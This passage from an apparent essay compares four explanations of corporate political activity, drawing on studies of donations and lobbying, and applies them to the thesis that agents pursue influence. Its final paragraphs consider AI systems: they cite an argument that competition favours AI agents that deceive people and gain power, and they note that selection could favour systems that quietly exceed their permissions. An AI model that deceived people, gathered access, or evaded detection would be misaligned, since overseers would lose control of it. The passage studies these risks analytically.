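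so the share that lobbies has risen from 10 to about 23 per cent. A researcher might conclude that firms learn to lobby as they mature, although none of them learned anything. Selection can't explain a single firm that changes course, however, as Microsoft did in the 1990s.

### Copying, common rules and shared training

DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main forces making organizations more bureaucratic and more alike. The paper describes three ways organizations become alike. They may come under political pressure, including from governments that fund or regulate them. When they are unsure what works, they copy similar organizations that seem more legitimate or successful. They also hire from the same professions, whose members bring the same ideas about how to run things. Leaders can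 therefore make their organizations more alike while trying to change them.

Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, retells the case of WNET, New York's public television station. Under President Reagan, WNET faced massive budget cuts and pressure not to upset its critics in Washington. It had many small, independent departments. Consultants advised a more top-down structure to make it seem modern, and it ended up looking like any other broadcaster.

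This case is hard to classify. If WNET's leaders reorganized to protect the station's funding, they were pursuing resources as a means to their mission, which is choice. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture on the paper's history, Powell (2023) makes the related criticism that the pressure from governments sounds like resource dependence, an older theory in which organizations comply with whoever controls what they need.

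Powell also expects selection to make organizations in the same niche similar where competition is fierce. Where it isn't, organizations in a well-structured field may become similar if they face common regulation, if success is ambiguous or unpredictable, or if professions are active in them. Lobbying fits the second condition well, since directors can rarely tell whether it changed a law.

The theory explains less about why organizations stay different, as Powell acknowledges in his lecture. In his early research, he found that family-owned publishers that each produced all kinds of books gave way to houses specializing in trade, scholarly or popular books. Publishers of each type may have become more alike, but the differences between types grew. Plywood cooperatives and their investor-owned rivals also stayed different for decades.

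### What each explanation predicts

| | Choice | Selection | Imitation | Managers' interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sudden regulatory threat | Firms with the most at stake soon lobby | Few firms change, but exposed firms that don't lobby gradually disappear | Firms follow prominent peers, even with little at stake | Managers react most if their own jobs or pay are at risk |
| Copying that brings no gain | Leaders stop once they notice | Firms that do it disappear if it is costly | It continues | It continues if managers enjoy it |
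| Weak oversight of managers | No extra spending | No extra spending | No extra spending | More spending |
| Founders compared with survivors | Alike if their circumstances are alike | Founders vary and survivors are alike | New fields vary and established ones are alike | Alike wherever hired managers are in charge |

Selection and imitation make similar predictions in the last row. Only records that follow each organization over time can separate them, by showing whether firms changed their own habits, as imitation predicts, or kept them while other firms disappeared, as selection predicts.

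The gap in ambition between small-firm founders and listed companies reflects which firms get listed rather than which survive, although it looks like the result of selection.

### Political spending as a perk

Of the four explanations, only managers' interests predicts more political spending where oversight is weak, which makes that prediction a useful test. *Corporate Political Donations* (Aggarwal, Meschke and Wang, 2012) covers donations that listed American companies made from their own funds between 1991 and 2004. The money went to national parties until a 2002 law banned such "soft money", and then to 527 committees, tax-exempt groups that raise money for political activities. Only 1,381 firms, about 11 per cent, made such donations.

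Donors had more spare cash than other firms but spent less on research and investment, the conditions in which Jensen expected managers to waste money. Firms also gave more if they had a large board, a chief executive who chaired it, or less ownership by institutions such as pension funds, all of which Aggarwal and colleagues associate with weaker oversight. Donors also bought more companies, and investors thought less of the purchases. Around the announcement, a donor's shares did about 0.66 percentage points worse than those of a comparable buyer that hadn't donated.

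An extra \$10,000 in donations was associated with a return 0.074 percentage points lower over the following year. For the median donor, worth \$1.8 billion, that is a loss of \$1.33 million, or 133 times the donation. The donation is too small to have caused this loss directly. Aggarwal and colleagues treat it as a symptom of wider conflicts between managers and shareholders, like a chief executive's personal use of the company jet.

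Some of their results don't fit this account well. If weak oversight explained both the donations and the poor returns, controlling for oversight should have weakened the link between them. Instead the estimate strengthened from −0.111 to −0.136, though in a much smaller sample. Aggarwal and colleagues accept that something other than managers' self-interest could explain the link. They also tried to isolate the effect of donating by using each firm's donations in 1992 to predict its later ones. But a company with poor managers in 1992 may still have had them in 1999, so this doesn't separate the effect of donations from that of poor management.

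Shapiro and Dowson (2012), writing for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, present this work as a challenge to a broad consensus. They note that it covers only soft money and 527 committees. Aggarwal and colleagues got similar results when they added donations by PACs and individuals, but they didn't study lobbying, on which companies typically spend much more.

Coates (2012), in *Corporate Politics, Governance, and Value Before and After Citizens United*, included lobbying in his study of corporate political activity. Among S&P 500 companies in most industries, political activity was more common where shareholders had less power, and politically active companies were worth less. According to the abstract of his draft on Election Law Blog, political activity was also associated with chief executives' use of corporate jets. Of the people who were chief executives in 2000 and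 had retired by 2011, 11 per cent obtained political positions after retiring, so chief executives may have benefited personally from good relations with politicians. An earlier paper by Coates found the same link between weak shareholder power and political activity from 1998 to 2004, after controlling for fixed differences between firms.

Regulated industries and those that depend on government were an exception. Political activity there was nearly universal, and Coates found no correlation with shareholders' power or the firm's value. Both findings fit choice, because a company with a lot at stake should lobby however closely its owners watch it. The missing correlation is the weaker evidence, since there is little variation to explain when almost every company is active. Managers' interests seem to matter more where political activity is optional.

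*SEC's Non-Decision Decision on Corporate Political Activity a Policy and Political Mistake* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2013) cites a study by Brasher and Lowery (2006), which found that public companies, whose owners are dispersed, were more likely to lobby than otherwise similar private ones. Private owners who supervise their managers closely may stop them from spending money on politics for its own sake.

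Investors can have political preferences too. In *Investing in Influence*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2024) found that institutional investors' influence moved firms' political giving away from politicians who mattered to the business, and that the giving closely matched the personal donations of the investors' employees. The effect was larger for more partisan investors, and they attribute it more to the investors' own political views than to profit. Stronger owners may therefore replace the managers' preferences with their own instead of making political spending serve the firm.

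Strategic and personal motives are hard to separate because the same donation can serve both. *Motivations for Corporate Political Activity* used 6.8 million observations to compare the donations of chief executives with those of their companies' PACs. When a PAC gave to a candidate, the executives tended to give to the same one. They may have been helping the company with their own money, or the PAC may have been supporting their friends. The study concludes that both motives may operate at the same time.

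### Lobbyists who create demand for lobbying

Lobbyists also have interests of their own. Very few American companies had a Washington office before the 1970s, when new regulations and a weak economy drew business into politics, according to WorldCat's summary of a 2015 book by the political scientist Lee Drutman. Drutman (2012), in *The Business of America is Lobbying*, argues that opening an office led companies to value lobbying more over time, whatever had first brought them to Washington.

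In New America's *The Business of America is Lobbying*, Lee Drutman describes how companies that start lobbying come to lobby more. Their managers start to pay attention to politics and find more reasons to be involved. Once a company has set up a lobbying office, further lobbying costs less, and its lobbyists look for new issues. Drutman gives lobbyists much of the credit for persuading managers that politics could increase profits.

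Drutman's account fits two of the four explanations, choice and managers' interests. If the lobbyists were right that influence was useful, managers learned this and then pursued it, which is choice with a delay. If the lobbyists mainly wanted to keep their jobs, the growth served them more than the company. Drutman accepts that lobbying doesn't guarantee influence, so growth in spending isn't enough to decide between the two.

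Among firms that already lobbied, the response to the 2004 cut in H-1B visas depended on how much the visas mattered to the business. This counts somewhat against the second reading, because lobbyists looking for work would presumably have taken up the issue at firms with little need for visas too.

A better test would compare the issues on a company's lobbying reports before and after it hires its own lobbyists. The lobbyists have probably taught the company something if its revenue depends on the issues they add, but they are probably finding work for themselves if those issues barely affect it.

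A reviewer for Law & Liberty thought the "stickiness" of lobbying was Drutman's most convincing argument. The reviewer also warned that firms competing for a privilege can together spend more than it is worth. That seems unlikely for federal lobbying in general, because reported spending is so small compared with what is at stake, but it could happen on individual issues.

### Peers and sudden events

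Aggarwal and colleagues also found some evidence of imitation. Firms were more likely to donate when a larger share of their industry did. They estimate that if that share rose by ten percentage points, a firm with a 5 per cent chance of donating would have about an 11 per cent chance. The comparison allows for permanent differences between industries, such as any lasting tendency of tobacco companies to give more than clothing companies.

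Firms in an industry may lobby alike without imitating each other, because they face the same events. If Congress proposes a tobacco tax, every cigarette maker may donate without looking at what the others do. A clearer test of imitation would use something that leads one firm to lobby but doesn't affect its peers directly, such as its home-state senator joining an important committee. If firms in other states then started to lobby, they would probably be reacting to the first firm. Competitors might still do so to stop it from winning a rule that hurt them. Firms that share a director with it but sell something else would have less reason to do that, so a response from them would be better evidence of imitation.

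Selection works slowly, so sudden events help to separate it from choice. Local governments in the housing crisis, companies that needed visas, exporters in Choi's 2025 study and Nvidia after the limits on its chip sales all sought more influence when the stakes rose, as we would expect if organizations choose to seek it.

Other responses to events are harder to explain as choices. Coates found that lobbying and PAC activity jumped after the *Citizens United* ruling of 2010, although the ruling concerned neither. Companies that had been politically active in 2008 were also worth less than others in 2010, which he takes as a sign that political activity partly caused their lower value. However, Congress passed major health and banking laws in 2010, which could have both encouraged lobbying and reduced the value of the firms they affected.

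Aggarwal and colleagues looked at companies that began donating when control of Congress or the Senate changed hands and gave mainly to the winning side. These firms were unlikely to be repaying old favours, and the new majority was well placed to help them, but their returns were still worse. If they donated as an investment, it seems to have been a poor one, at least within a year. The Cato Institute's *Quid Pro Quo* suggests that firms may keep giving partly because it is hard to tell whether the contributions are worthwhile.

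### What each explanation means for the thesis

Choice supports Goal Pursuit because leaders seek influence as a means to the organization's goal. It supports Goal Realization only if the leaders are right about what influence achieves. The evidence for choice is strongest where government matters most, such as in regulated industries and after sudden threats.

Selection supports Goal Realization only where survival serves an organization's final goal, and it does not support Goal Pursuit by reasoning agents. If organizations with influence survive more often because of it, influence was useful for survival, even if nobody sought it for that reason. But survival may not serve the mission. A charity that spends too much on fundraising may outlast its rivals and still help fewer patients than it could have.

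Imitation is harder to assess. Alchian thought it reasonable to copy successful firms when nobody can tell which action is best. A leader who copies a rival's lobbying office for that reason is still looking for a means to an end, though she relies on the rival's judgment. If the copying continues when it brings no benefit, it supports neither claim.

Managers' interests support neither claim at the level of the organization, because the spending serves the manager and may cost the owners money. They show that many people with different values want pay, status and security. But people share a biology and a social life that make them care about status for its own sake. An artificial agent without those ambitions might not seek influence in the same way, so evidence about managers is a poor guide to its behaviour. However, an AI system that learned from human writing might also learn to act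 like an ambitious person.

Defenders of the thesis can reasonably reply that selection could act on AI systems too. Developers produce many versions of a system and keep only some, and customers decide which ones stay in use. If systems that gather more data, permissions and users tend to stay in use longer, they will become more common even if none of them reasons about power. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and between armed forces would favour AI agents that deceive people and gain power. On this view, dangerous behaviour could spread even if Goal Pursuit were not true of any reasoning agent.

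Selection could also work much faster on AI systems than on companies. In the earlier example, the odds that a surviving firm lobbies rise by a factor of 0.95/0.92 each year. Lobbying would spread from a tenth of firms to half when

$$\frac{1}{9}\left(\frac{0.95}{0.92}\right)^{t} = 1,$$

which takes about 68 years. If developers replaced AI systems every month and the advantage per round were the same, it would take less than six years. Copying is more exact as well, because a company that imitates a rival usually gets some details wrong, while a copy of a model can be identical to the original.

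Which AI systems spread would depend on what people reward, just as moving the petrol stations changes which of Alchian's travellers are still on the road. Companies survive by making a profit, and political influence can help them do that. Developers and customers could withdraw any AI system that took more access than they gave it, and selection would then favour systems that stay within their limits. It would also favour systems that exceed those limits unnoticed, so the outcome depends on how well people can detect violations. The corporate record is not encouraging, because companies can seek a good deal of influence that never appears in the lobbying register.
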